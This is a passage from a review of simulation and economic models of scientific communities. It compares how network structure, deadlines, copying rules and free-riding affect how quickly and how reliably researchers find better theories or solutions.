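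One set of simulations ran for up to about 10,000 rounds and measured whether, and how quickly, every active member's belief passed 0.99. The student network was always the slowest to agree. Even on the easiest problem, where the new method succeeded 55 percent of the time, it needed nearly 1,500 rounds, while the other networks agreed very quickly. On harder problems, it was also less likely than most of the others to have reached a correct consensus by the cut-off. But when the new method succeeded 50.5 percent of the time, the average belief was about the same in every network. The largest connected group of students was also more likely than the whole student network to have agreed on the truth.

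A planner who counted only full agreement would therefore have rated the student network much lower than a planner who looked at what its members generally believed. The people who still rejected the better method tended to be in small groups on the edge of the network. They hardly delay a decision that needs only a majority, but if it needs everyone's cooperation, they may delay it past the deadline.

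In another set of simulations, Michalski and colleagues stopped after 110 rounds, one for each day, and recorded the average belief and the share of members choosing the better method. They used a fairly easy problem and ran each network 10,000 times. Averaged over these runs, both measures rose steadily in the networks with fixed links. In the student network, both rose overall but sometimes dipped because people who had lost contact came back with their old beliefs. When members revised their beliefs only every three, five or ten days, the community moved in the same direction but more slowly.

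The student network was slow mainly because parts of it were sometimes cut off completely. Its small number of links can't be the main reason, since the ring had slightly fewer. When the researchers froze the network as it was on a single day, agreement across the whole community became very unlikely, because the separate parts could never exchange evidence. When contacts could change, people carried results from one part to another. This is one network from one semester, but it suggests that a fragmented community should reconnect its groups well before a deadline.

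The drawback of missing links is easier to see when lock-in is impossible. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated 24 researchers who compared two theories of combustion. In the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so a burned material should get lighter. In the oxygen theory, burning takes up oxygen, so the material can get heavier. For the first 80 rounds, the evidence showed a loss of mass, and the researchers came to favor phlogiston. After that, the evidence showed a gain. Four researchers still saw the full evidence, while the other 20 saw only a weak version of the observations that distinguished the theories.

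The simulation ran 50 times for each network, stopping after 600 rounds. The measure was the average probability that the 20 poorly informed researchers gave to the oxygen theory. They changed their minds quickly in the complete network and the wheel, and more slowly in a network of two tight groups joined by seven links. In the ring, their support for oxygen was still rising when the simulation ended.

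The wheel has 46 links and the complete network has 276, so a sixth of the links was enough for a fast revision. But the researcher at the center of the wheel was one of the four with full evidence. A poorly informed researcher there would probably have helped less.

The outcome also depended on what the researchers told one another. In a separate comparison on the complete network, the poorly informed group moved close to certainty about oxygen when its members heard how strongly others favored each theory. When they heard only what others expected to observe under each theory, or nothing, they had not got that far by round 600. So contact with everyone may not be enough to meet a deadline if people share their predictions but not their overall judgments.

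Hallgren and colleagues note that the researchers in their model do not choose experiments. Evidence about both theories keeps arriving whatever the researchers believe, so the model includes the delay caused by missing links but not the protection they might provide against lock-in. It therefore can't show that the complete network is better overall, but it does show that a sparse community may be slow to correct a mistake it has already made, which matters if important evidence arrives late.

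Two models of group decisions from outside the philosophy of science raise a different possibility, that slower decisions are more accurate whatever the network looks like. Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, also found that groups with fewer connections decide more accurately but more slowly. Members of these groups change their opinions by interacting with neighbors, without running experiments. *Quantifying the impact of network structure on speed and accuracy* (2019) varied how strongly group members influenced one another. Slower decisions were again more accurate, but network structure made little difference to accuracy among groups that took equally long to decide.

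If research worked like that, a community with a fixed amount of time would gain little from rearranging its links and should think mainly about how long to wait before deciding. But neither model has the kind of lock-in that Zollman studied. In his model, waiting doesn't help once everyone has dropped the better theory, so it matters what the community does before then.

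## Simulations of search among many possible solutions

The communities described so far choose between two existing theories. Researchers are often looking instead for something nobody has thought of yet, such as a combination of drugs that works. In a second set of simulations, they face thousands or even millions of possible solutions and can examine only a few at a time. Well-connected communities again tend to settle on a solution sooner, and poorly connected ones often find a better one, but for a different reason than in the two-theory simulations.

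### How a search gets stuck

These simulations arrange the possible solutions as a landscape, where similar solutions lie close together and height represents quality. A researcher makes a small change to their current solution and keeps it if it helps. This process, called hill climbing, ends when no small change helps. The researcher has then reached a peak, though there may be a much higher one elsewhere.

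Suppose a treatment has three optional components. It cures 60 percent of patients with none of them, at most 50 percent with only one, and 90 percent with all three. A doctor who starts with none, tries one change at a time and keeps only changes that help will never get past 60 percent, even though every trial gives an accurate result.

The most common landscape of this kind is the NK model, from theoretical biology. A solution consists of N components, each set to 0 or 1. Each component makes a random contribution to quality that depends on its own setting and the settings of K others, and the solution's score is the average of these contributions. If K is 0, researchers can improve each component separately, so there is only one peak. As K increases, improving one component is more likely to lower the contributions of others, and the landscape becomes more rugged.

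At the extreme, where every component depends on all the others, neighboring solutions have unrelated scores. Any solution has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak, meaning that it is better than all N of its neighbors. With 20 components, there are about a million solutions and about 50,000 peaks, only one of which is the highest. Most simulations use a moderate K, so that there are many peaks but good solutions still tend to be near other good ones.

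Researchers can also copy a colleague, which lets them leave a low peak. But if everyone copies the same colleague, they all end up on the same hill.

### March's slow learners

The idea that quick learners can make a group worse off goes back to March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He simulated an organization of 50 people in a world with 30 yes-or-no facts. Each person starts with a random mixture of true beliefs, false beliefs and blanks. The organization also has a "code", its official beliefs, which starts out blank. In every round:

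1. Wherever a person disagrees with the code, they adopt the code's belief with a fixed probability, the learning rate.
2. The code shifts toward the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than it is.

Nobody in March's model observes the world directly, so the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it. If the code stays the same, people with a learning rate of 0.9 lose 90 percent of their disagreements with it in one round. At a rate of 0.1, this takes about 22 rounds, which gives the code much more time to learn from them. In the simulations, everyone eventually held the same beliefs, including false ones, and fast learners reached this state sooner. Organizations ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly and the people learned slowly.

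An organization with some fast and some slow learners also ended up with more knowledge than one where everybody learned at the same average rate. Before agreement was complete, the slow learners produced most of this benefit, but it went mainly to the fast learners, so nobody has a selfish reason to learn slowly.

Replacing people had a similar effect to slowing their learning. Newcomers knew less than those they replaced, but more of what they knew was new to the code. After 20 rounds, moderate turnover had improved the code if people learned fast but made it worse if they learned slowly, because in that case the organization already had plenty of variety and was not making enough use of it. *Cautious Exploitation*, a later paper on how organizations search, also supports slow learning, finding that revising beliefs slowly while mostly choosing what currently looks best works well in many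 settings.

### When the slower network overtakes

David Lazer and Allan Friedman combined networks with rugged landscapes in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They simulated 100 problem solvers on an NK landscape. In each round, each solver copies the best of their neighbors' solutions if it is better than their own. Otherwise they change one component of their own solution at random and keep the change if it helps.

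Lazer and Friedman compared networks that spread information quickly, which they called efficient, with inefficient ones, in which people had links only to those nearby. On a complex problem, the efficient networks produced better solutions early on, but the inefficient ones did better in the long run. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected networks did best.

A rough calculation shows why a complete network leads at first and is later overtaken. In a complete network, everyone copies the best starting solution in the first round. If solutions have 20 components, 100 people who each try one change at random will miss any particular change only 0.6 percent of the time, so they find nearly every available improvement immediately. Each step uphill then takes at most about two rounds, one to find it and one to copy it. If the peak is five steps away, the whole community reaches it in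 about ten rounds and can't improve its solution after that.

In a ring of 100 people, a solution spreads by one person in each direction per round, so the best starting solution would need 50 rounds to reach everyone. Meanwhile, people on the far side are improving other solutions, one of which may eventually prove better. The ring's average score stays below the complete network's for a while because many people are still working on poor solutions. The ring can overtake the complete network once that network has stopped improving and the ring's better solutions have had time to spread.

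There is therefore no single round at which the lead changes. On a landscape with one peak it never does, because everyone eventually reaches the top and the complete network gets there first. On a rugged landscape, the change comes later if good solutions must pass through more people. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced Lazer and Friedman's long-run result with 100 people and solutions of 15 components. Their inefficient networks were ahead when the simulation ended at round 200. But each person in these networks had 19 neighbors, so solutions spread much faster than they would in a ring.

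The best evidence on how the length of a deadline affects the choice of network comes from a model with only two options. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, simulated researchers choosing between options that succeed 50 and 49 percent of the time, with one trial per researcher per round. They recorded how many members favored the better option after 2,000 rounds and after 10,000. In groups of 12, a moderately dense network was best after 2,000 rounds, but the sparsest networks were best after 10,000. In larger groups, up to 96, a moderate density was best at both points, but the best density fell from about 35 percent of possible links at 2,000 rounds to about 20 percent at 10,000. So more time favors fewer links, and larger groups need more time before very sparse networks do best.

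In groups of 48, roughly 80 percent of members on average favored the better option after 2,000 rounds, both in the sparsest networks and in those with 78 percent of possible links. Most runs in the sparse networks ended with a large majority favoring the better option, while in the dense networks everyone was right in about three quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. At a deadline, the sparse network is therefore much safer when a majority is enough to act, but the dense one is more likely to reach unanimous agreement.

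With a known deadline, the dense network is better if time runs out before the lead changes, and the sparse one if it runs out afterward. When the end may come at any time, the size of each lead matters as well. Suppose the dense network leads by an amount a until round c, and the sparse one leads by b from then on. If there is a constant chance h per round that time runs out, the sparse network has the better solution on average when

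1/h > c / ln(1 + b/a).

If the lead changes at round 30 and the two leads are equal, the expected time left has to be more than 43 rounds for the sparse network to do better on average. If the sparse network's later lead is only a tenth of the dense network's early one, the expected time left has to be more than 315 rounds. This condition differs from the earlier break-even formula because a community that is still searching already has a solution it can use, so it doesn't score zero.

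### Fast networks with few links

In *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues measured separately whether a community found the best solution and how long it took to agree. Each hypothesis, such as a drug dose, is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The landscape above this line has a broad hump that peaks at 0.85 and a narrow spike that peaks at 0.95.

Fifty researchers start at random points. In each round, a researcher who has a neighbor with a better hypothesis moves about halfway toward the best one they can see, with a small random error. Because researchers never experiment on their own, they find the spike only if someone starts on it or lands on it while moving toward a colleague. In a complete network, everyone heads for the same point and roughly halves the distance in each round. After seven rounds, even a researcher who started at the other end of the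 line is within about 1 percent of the line's length from that point, and the community has little chance of finding anything new.

Grim and colleagues measured a landscape's difficulty by the probability that the best of the community's random starting points is not on the slopes of the highest peak. They called this probability the fiendishness index and raised it by making the peaks sharper. They ran each network 1,000 times at each level of sharpness, for 100 rounds per run, and counted a run as a success if at least one researcher got higher than the top of the hump.

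| Position of the spike | Sharpness | Ring | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off center | 2 | over 70% | just over 20% |
| Off center | 3 | 60% | 18% |
| In the center | 2 | over 95% | just over 25% |
| On a line whose ends join up | 1 | about 80% | 48% |
| On a line whose ends join up | 1.5 | about 60% | about 32% |

The ring's advantage is far larger than the eight points it had in Zollman's simulations of ten researchers. But the advantage depends on details that real researchers would not know in advance. Moving the spike to the center doesn't change the fiendishness index, but it makes the ring much more successful because people crossing the hump pass through the middle. The advantage may also depend on the size of the community. When Grim and colleagues simulated 1,000 researchers with about ten contacts each, every network they tried succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs.

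The ring was also the slowest network to reach agreement, and the complete network was the fastest. Among the large networks, the time to agreement closely followed the average path length, but the chance of success did not. Average path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two people. It is almost 13 in a ring of 50 and one in a complete network.

A community can shorten its paths without adding links. One of the eight networks was a "small world", a ring in which each link had a 9 percent chance of being redirected to someone at random. The small world found the spike about as often as the ring did but agreed sooner. If this holds more generally, a community with a deadline could keep most of the benefit of having few links, with less delay, as long as a few of those links connect distant groups.

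Average times to agreement can mislead. On most of the landscapes, they fell as the problems became very hard, because more communities quickly agreed on the hump. Among the communities that agreed on the spike, harder problems took longer. A field that reaches consensus quickly may have an easy problem, or it may have missed the best answer to a hard one.

### Whom people copy

In the simulations so far, everyone copies the best solution they can see. Barkoczi and Galesic showed that the comparison between networks can reverse when people copy in a different way. In nine of their ten networks, each of the 100 members had 19 neighbors, so these networks differed only in how the links were arranged. In the tenth, everyone was linked to everyone else. In each round, people looked at either three or nine of their neighbors. Some groups considered the best solution in that sample, and others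 considered the most common one. People adopted it only if it was better than their own, and otherwise they tried a small change to their own solution.

When simulated agents looked at three neighbors and considered the best solution among them, they found better solutions in the long run in inefficient networks, but when they considered the most common solution, they did better in efficient ones. Barkoczi and Galesic call this second rule conformity, and in every network they tried, it also led to better final solutions than copying the best.

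Conformity can preserve variety in this model because people work on their own whenever their sample contains no majority, as Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*. At first nearly all solutions are different, so almost everyone searches alone. A solution starts to spread only after several people have arrived at it. Because the copying rule already slows down agreement, the community can use a network that passes on good solutions quickly without agreeing too soon. Small samples help because they make it harder to find something to copy early on. Social pressure to conform, by contrast, probably reduces variety.

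Conformity is also slower. Groups that copied the best solution were ahead of conforming groups in the short run, and they also reached the top first on a landscape with a single peak. A community should therefore copy its most successful members if it expects to be stopped early or if its problem is easy.

Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, made a smaller change to the rule. She compared communities in which people always copy the best solution they can see with communities in which they copy a randomly chosen neighbor who is doing better. Under the second rule, nobody's solution gets worse from one round to the next. Each community had 100 members and searched a landscape of 20 components. People copied only every few rounds and made small changes on their own in between.

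In one of her examples, each member has a one-half chance of seeing any other member's solution. If everyone copies the best solution they can see, half of the community moves to the best one, half of the rest move to the second-best, and so on. After one round, about 94 percent of people hold one of the four best solutions. Under the other rule, someone in the middle of the ranking sees about 25 better solutions and is equally likely to move to any of them. The community then searches around many decent solutions before it agrees on one.

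Communities whose members copied their best colleague were ahead at first and usually agreed sooner, but those whose members copied a better colleague at random ended up with better solutions. In this example, both communities had stopped changing by round 30, so the random copiers must have taken the lead before then. Random copying was therefore the better rule for a deadline of 30 rounds or more. This delay is short compared with the delays caused by removing links in the two-theory simulations, although a round may represent a different amount of work in each model.

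The rule also removes most of the advantage of having fewer links. As Wu made the networks denser, the communities that copied the best did markedly worse, while those that used the rule stayed about as accurate.

The result was less consistent when people copied in every round. Suppose a community has found two promising solutions, and the slightly worse one leads to a middling peak while the other leads to a high one. If everyone takes the better solution, they will all reach the high peak. If the community splits, the people climbing the lower peak may reach the top first and attract everyone else before anyone has got far up the higher one. Splitting up helps only if each group has time to finish its climb, and the groups had that time when people copied less often.

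Wu found the same conflict of interest as March. In a community where 40 percent of people copied a random colleague who was doing better than they were, and the rest copied the best performer, everyone ended up with the same solution. That solution was better than the one found when everyone copied the best performer, but the people who copied the best performer had higher scores along the way.

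### Local peaks and bad luck

In both families of models, everyone may move away from the best option, and temporary variety makes this less likely but takes time. The cause differs, because Zollman's researchers are misled by bad luck. On the simplest landscapes, people see exactly how good each solution they try is, so a community stuck on a local peak may still be right about everything it has tried.

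Larger trials, or a rule against dropping a theory without strong evidence, would therefore protect the four medical researchers from the beginning of this report but would not help the doctor with the three-component treatment. That doctor needs someone who starts from a different treatment or makes a bigger change. Reluctance to copy others can help in both cases because it keeps people working on separate ideas.

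The choice of solution also tends to matter more in these simulations than in Zollman's, where the two methods are almost equally good. A local peak can be far below the highest one. Barkoczi and Galesic, like Lazer and Friedman before them, raised their scores to the eighth power to represent problems in which most solutions are mediocre and only a few are very good. A solution that was originally 90 percent as good as the best then counts for only 43 percent as much, which makes it easier to justify waiting for a better one.

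Grim and colleagues object that models with a few slot machines leave out how close hypotheses are to each other, which affects how researchers revise their ideas. They concede that these models can represent a researcher's uncertainty about how well a hypothesis works, which their own model leaves out.

Most real research involves both difficulties. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations in which between 20 and 200 scientists collected noisy data, built theories from them and borrowed parts of one another's theories. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had, and they consistently overrated their own. After 300 rounds, communities with a stronger preference for apparently successful theories had fewer very bad theories, but their best theories were worse and their average quality was slightly lower. Louis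 and Dubova then searched for the ways of working that made theories look most successful to the scientists. Compared with randomly chosen ways of working, these ranked at about the 81st percentile for how good the theories seemed and the 32nd for how good they were. A community in this position could reach its deadline believing that it had done well, with no data of its own to correct that belief.

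## Economic models of researchers who weigh the future

Zollman's scientists are myopic, so they never put off an experiment in the hope that a colleague will run it. Forward-looking researchers may wait, because they can often learn as much from someone else's experiment as from their own. If an experiment is costly, each would rather leave it to the others, which economists call free-riding.

In the earlier example with a safe and a risky option, trying the risky option lowers the current round's payoff by 0.3 and adds an average of 0.1 to every later round. If a colleague is about to try it and will share the result at once, a researcher who waits avoids the 0.3 reduction and loses nothing. If both researchers wait, nobody tries the option. But if the colleague's result takes d extra rounds to arrive, a researcher who waits loses an average of 0.1 in each of those rounds, so a researcher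 with enough time left should try the option too if d is more than three.

Slow communication may therefore have a benefit besides limiting the spread of misleading chance results. Forward-looking researchers run more experiments when links are missing, because they can't rely on hearing the answer from others soon. The community produces more evidence as a result, but it takes longer to reach everyone.

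### Twelve researchers in three networks

Wuggenig (2014), in *Learning faster or more precisely?*, calculated how much forward-looking researchers experiment in a complete network, a ring and a star, where everyone is linked only to one central researcher. Later papers cite it under the name Salish. The safe option pays nothing. The risky one pays 1 per round on average if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. A good risky option produces a breakthrough with probability π in a round of full-time work, and a bad one never does, so a single breakthrough proves that the option is good.

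Researchers can experiment for two rounds, because research funding usually lasts only a few years. After that they only pass on reports, which travel one link per round. Anyone who hears of a breakthrough permanently switches to the risky option.

In Wuggenig's main illustration, π is 0.2 and each round of delay reduces a payoff's value by 10 percent. A lone researcher then experiments if the risky option has at least a 26 percent chance of being good. In a complete network of twelve, researchers work on the risky option full-time only if that chance is above 46 percent. From 26 to 46 percent, they split their time between the two options.

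The table applies Wuggenig's formulas to twelve researchers who start out thinking the option has a 30 percent chance of being good. Part-time work counts as a fraction of an experiment.

| Network | Experiments in total | Chance of discovering a good option | Round in which the last researcher hears | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 12 | 93% | never | 0.01 |
| Complete | 1.6 | 28% | 1 | 0.07 |
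| Star | 1.8 | 31% | 2 | 0.07 |
| Ring | 2.1 | 34% | 6 | 0.07 |

The twelve researchers each run a full experiment when none are linked, but they run fewer than two in total when all are linked. They experiment slightly more in the ring and the star than in the fully linked network because some results arrive late.

The extra discoveries in the ring don't make its members better off than those in the complete network. Researchers who divide their time must be indifferent between experimenting and waiting, or they would do only one of them. Waiting therefore has the same value in both networks, and the ring's additional experiments exactly offset its delays. In the star, the outer researchers are also as well off as members of the complete network. Only the central researcher is better off, because they see everyone's results without running any experiments.

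Which network has the highest total payoff depends on how promising the option looks. If links are free and nobody experiments again after a failed first round, Wuggenig's conditions for these twelve researchers are as follows:

- Below 26 percent, nobody experiments in any of the three networks, so they tie.
- From 26 to 42 percent, the star is best because its central researcher saves the cost of experimenting and the others make up for it.
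- Above 42 percent, the outer researchers are already working full-time and can't do any more to replace the missing work. The star's lead shrinks and at some point turns into a deficit.
- Above 46 percent, everyone experiments full-time in all three networks. The complete network is best because the same results arrive sooner.

The ring does as well as the complete network until its members are working full-time, and then it does worse. So fewer links raise reliability only for options that look so unpromising that people want to leave them to others.

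Which network is best can depend on how much researchers discount the future. For some starting beliefs, the outer researchers in the star network experiment in both rounds, while everyone in the other networks stops after one. The star is then best if researchers hardly discount the future, and the complete network is best if they discount it heavily and links are free.

Patience doesn't always favor fewer links, though. Wuggenig also compared the networks for about 9,800 combinations of π and the discount factor, starting from a belief of 45 percent. With five researchers, the complete network was best in 37.4 percent of cases, the star in 17.6 percent and the ring in 7.4 percent, with ties in the rest. The complete network did best mainly where patience and the chance of a breakthrough were both high. With 25 researchers, it was best in 61.2 percent of cases and the star in 1.3 percent.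 But a complete network of 25 has 300 links, so even a cost of 0.001 per link made it worse than the alternatives in every case.

The networks in the table's example can also be compared at a fixed deadline. If the option is good, a member of the complete network has a 28 percent chance of knowing this after the first round, and that chance never rises. The outer researchers in the star reach 31 percent after the second round. Members of the ring pass 28 percent only after the fifth. A star would therefore be more reliable than the complete network for a deadline two rounds away, and a ring would be more reliable than the complete network for a deadline five rounds away. These delays are far shorter than the hundreds of rounds in Zollman's simulations, although the rounds aren't comparable. The calculation assumes that the researchers expect to keep benefiting after the deadline. If they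 didn't, they would experiment less.

### Fast but shallow, deep but slow

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, analyzed a similar problem without the two-round limit and for communities of any size. A new method is either good or useless, and working on it costs c per unit of time. A good method produces successes worth x each at random, averaging one per unit of time, while a useless one produces none. Researchers see their own and their neighbors' successes, but not how hard their neighbors are trying. They discount later payoffs at rate r.

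A researcher who has seen a success knows that the method is good and uses it from then on, which is worth y = (x − c)/r. Until then, the researcher grows more pessimistic about the method the longer they go without seeing one.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that each researcher should follow a cutoff strategy, experimenting at full effort up to a certain time, then stopping unless a neighbor succeeds. If a researcher planned to take a break and then try again, moving a little of the later work into the break would make any success come sooner. It would also add to the researcher's total effort if a neighbor succeeded during the break, because the researcher would then work full-time afterward anyway.

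The time at which a researcher stops depends on how quickly they expect to hear from others. Suppose that, if the method is good, news of a neighbor's success arrives at a constant rate b. A researcher who thinks the method is good with probability p should continue as long as

p × (x + y × r/(r + b)) > c.

If no news is coming, b is zero and a success is worth its full x + y. As b grows, the second term shrinks, because the researcher would soon have learned that the method is good without doing any work. When news arrives very fast, only the immediate payoff x matters, so a forward-looking researcher surrounded by quick and active colleagues behaves like a myopic one.

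Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn illustrate their results with x = 4, c = 3 and r = 0.5, so y = 2. A lone researcher experiments as long as p is above 0.5, while a myopic one stops at 0.75. If everyone starts at 0.6, experiments are worthwhile only for the information they provide.

In a complete network, all the researchers together experiment exactly as much as one person would alone. The last person to stop has seen all the results and expects no more from the others, so they face the same decision as a lone researcher. The odds that the method is good start at 1.5 to 1, and the community stops when they reach 1 to 1. A run of failures lowers the odds by a third if a good method had a two-thirds chance of producing it. The community therefore discovers a good method only a third of the time, regardless of its size. Additional researchers share the effort and bring the answer sooner, but they don't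 make it more reliable. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this kind of learning "fast but shallow".

They call learning in an endless line of researchers, each of whom sees only two neighbors, "deep but slow". With the same numbers, each person experiments for only about 0.08 units of time, but there are infinitely many people, so some are bound to succeed if the method is good. The news then spreads along the line. When Kata succeeds, her neighbor John goes back to work, and when John succeeds, so does his other neighbor, Iris. Everyone learns the truth eventually, but someone who stops without a success waits an average of about 6.6 units of time for a neighbor to succeed. If r is the rate at which time may run out, the community can expect to have only two units.

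When researchers discount future payoffs, the gain in reliability and the loss of speed almost cancel out. The method is worth an average of 0.41 to each person in the line and 0.40 to each member of a very large complete network. A researcher working alone can expect 0.11, and someone who knew the truth from the start would get 1.2.

Networks between these extremes do better than both. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's first theorem covers very large random networks in which everyone has about the same number of links. As links are added, the total information the community ever produces falls. The average payoff rises at first, then stays at its highest level over a wide middle range, where each researcher has many links but only to a tiny share of the community. It falls once everyone is linked to a substantial share.

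The highest payoff in this example is 0.60. If researchers choose their own effort, no network can give every member more than this, because somebody has to run the experiments and that person can't gain from others' discoveries without waiting.

The conflict between payoff and learning is sharper in networks with a central group. In a very large star, the outer researchers get the full payoff of 0.60, but the community discovers a good method only 75 percent of the time. The center hears of any success immediately and passes it on fast enough to discourage the others from experimenting. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that when researchers are too pessimistic to experiment for the immediate payoff, no network of this type can achieve both complete learning and the highest payoff, except in borderline cases.

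### How late the news has to be

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also consider a community in which everyone sees everyone else's successes after a fixed delay s. This is close to the arrangement described at the beginning of this report in which groups work separately and pool their results later. The delay has to be long enough to make people experiment even though they know that the answer is coming. The shortest delay that allows a very large community to learn the truth for certain can be found in four steps:

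1. A success is worth x immediately and y in the future.
2. If others will reveal the answer after a delay s anyway, an early success adds only the part of y that comes before then, which is (1 − exp(−rs)) × y.
3. A researcher with an initial belief p₀ is just willing to experiment when p₀ × (x + (1 − exp(−rs)) × y) = c.
4. With x = 4, c = 3 and p₀ = 0.6, y is 1/r and the condition becomes 1 − exp(−rs) = r. So s = −ln(1 − r)/r.

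In a large random network, the delay comes from the number of steps news must travel. The same value of s then determines how many links the community can have. In a community of N people, full learning requires no more than about ln(N)/s links per person. The table gives the results for three values of the discount rate r, which can also be read as the rate at which time may run out.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
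|---|---|---|---|
| Average time left | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Delay needed for full learning | 1.15 | 1.39 | 2.01 |
| Chance that time runs out during this delay | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Most links per person among a million people | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Chance that a complete network discovers a good method | 60% | 33% | 11% |

Impatient researchers care less about the future benefits of a discovery, so they experiment only if they would otherwise wait a long time for the answer. A community of impatient researchers must therefore have fewer links if it is to be certain of finding the truth. But impatience also makes late answers less valuable. At r = 0.8, the community in which everyone eventually learns the truth has an 80 percent chance of running out of time first. At r = 1, even a lone researcher would not experiment, so no delay would help.

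With a shorter delay, researchers make fewer discoveries but make them sooner. With r = 0.5, a delay of 1 gives an 82 percent chance of discovering a good method, and a very short delay gives 50 percent. When the end may come at any time, the lower chance of discovery and the earlier timing cancel out. If the method is good, researchers have a 50 percent chance of finding out before time runs out with any delay up to 1.39. This is because, as in Wuggenig's ring, people who are indifferent between experimenting and waiting must get the same value from waiting in every case. The complete network with no delay does worse, at 33 percent, because its members see one another's lack of success and become discouraged while they are still deciding whether to continue.

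A known deadline changes the comparison. Suppose a funder needs an answer by time 1 and the researchers still discount at 0.5. Pooling results just before the deadline gives the funder about an 82 percent chance of learning about a good method, compared with 50 percent after a very short delay and 33 percent with no delay. A delay of 1.39 would be certain to reveal the method, but only after the deadline. Zollman's ring networks likewise did best when a known deadline left them just enough time.

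Wuggenig cites a related result by Bimpikis and Drakopoulos, who showed that collecting results and releasing them after a well-chosen delay can eliminate the loss from free-riding. This requires someone who can withhold results and knows how long to wait. If the right delay depends on r and few people know r, that person may easily choose a delay that is too long.

### When one more link makes a researcher stop

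*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) presents a model with the shortest possible fixed deadline, since it has only two periods. Researchers choose between a safe and a risky option in the first period, may see some of one another's results, and then choose again in the second.

Suppose that two researchers choose between a safe option and a risky one over two periods that count equally. They think the risky option has a 60 percent chance of being good. A good option succeeds half the time and a bad one never does, so one success proves that the option is good. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth −0.5, and the safe option is worth 0. Trying the risky option in the first period therefore loses 0.05 on average, but a researcher who then knows it is good can expect to gain 0.25 by choosing it in the second.

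If the two never see each other's results, both explore, and their combined expected payoff is 0.05. As the chance of seeing the other's result rises to two thirds, their combined payoff rises to 0.10. Just above two thirds, one of them decides to wait for the other's result, and the combined payoff drops to 0.075. It returns to only 0.10 when they are certain to see each other's results, whereas it would be 0.125 if both still explored.

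Better communication helps until it makes a researcher stop exploring. Manso and Pourbabaee prove that the same is true in larger groups whose links form at random. In their example with 16 researchers, the total payoff rises as links become more likely but drops each time another researcher stops exploring, with the largest drop when the first one stops.

These drops shrink as the population grows, because each person's experiment matters less. In a very large population with the same payoffs, everyone explores if people have fewer than about 0.8 contacts on average. Above that, the share who explore is inversely proportional to the number of contacts, at about 41 percent with two contacts and 10 percent with eight. The average researcher therefore still has about 0.8 contacts who are exploring, so additional links bring no more information, and the average payoff levels off instead of falling.

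The case against communication is weaker than the two-person example suggests. One additional link can do real harm in a small field, but it makes no difference on average in a large field where each person still knows only a few others. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that payoffs fall in very large communities only when each person is linked to a substantial share of the others, a case that Manso and Pourbabaee's large populations exclude.

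Researchers' willingness to explore also depends on how far results travel. If they pass results along every chain of contacts, a large connected group forms once people have more than one contact on average. Manso and Pourbabaee show that the confidence needed for everyone to explore then rises sharply, particularly when successes are rare. But people explore more readily when the number of contacts varies more around the same average, since they can't count on hearing from anyone.

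In all these cases, researchers explore less than would be best for the group because they ignore the value of their results to others. This suggests that cutting links compensates for poor incentives without correcting them. A community that rewarded people for useful results could keep its links and still run enough experiments.

### When free-riding can be overcome

All three models assume that a single success settles the question. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it also makes free-riding unusually hard to prevent, as Hörner, Klein and Rady (2020) show in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*. They study researchers who see everything the others do, including whether they are experimenting. Such a group can discourage free-riding by threatening that if anyone stops experimenting too early, everyone else will stop as well.

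The threat doesn't work if one success is conclusive. After a success, everyone will use the method whatever anyone did before, so the others can't withhold anything from a free-rider. Hörner and colleagues prove that in this case the group will give up at the same level of confidence as a lone researcher, even under the best possible arrangement.

If evidence builds up gradually, however, the threat can eliminate free-riding. In one of their examples, five researchers would do best as a group to keep experimenting until the chance that the risky option is good falls to 27 percent. A lone researcher would stop at 45 percent. Five who respond only to the current evidence would start cutting back at 53 percent and stop at 40 percent. With the threat, they can continue to 27 percent if they can react to one another quickly enough. A fully connected community could then communicate quickly and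 still run all the experiments it needs, so free-riding would not be a reason to remove links.

People may not behave this way. Hörner and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein on the conclusive case, in which participants did not follow the best arrangement but tended to take turns experimenting. Taking turns might still help. Wuggenig points out that researchers in a complete network would probably do better if some experimented while others waited, and that the star might then lose its advantage.

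The assumption that only good news is conclusive also removes much of the danger that Zollman studied. A good method can still go undiscovered because nobody succeeds in time, but no amount of disappointing evidence can outweigh a success. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn note that Bala and Goyal's royal family would do no lasting damage in their own model, since a success elsewhere in the population would eventually spread to everyone. If successes can be flukes and failures can be bad luck, missing links could keep misleading results from spreading and encourage more experiments, but they would also delay more of the information researchers need.

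The researchers in these models are also identical and gain nothing from being first. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn acknowledge that the first person to succeed may earn more than those who follow. Scientists compete for credit, and someone who expects most of it to go to the discoverer has less reason to wait for others' results. A field that strongly rewards priority may therefore have little free-riding even if everyone shares results immediately. Free-riding is more likely for work that earns little credit, such as repeating someone else's experiment.

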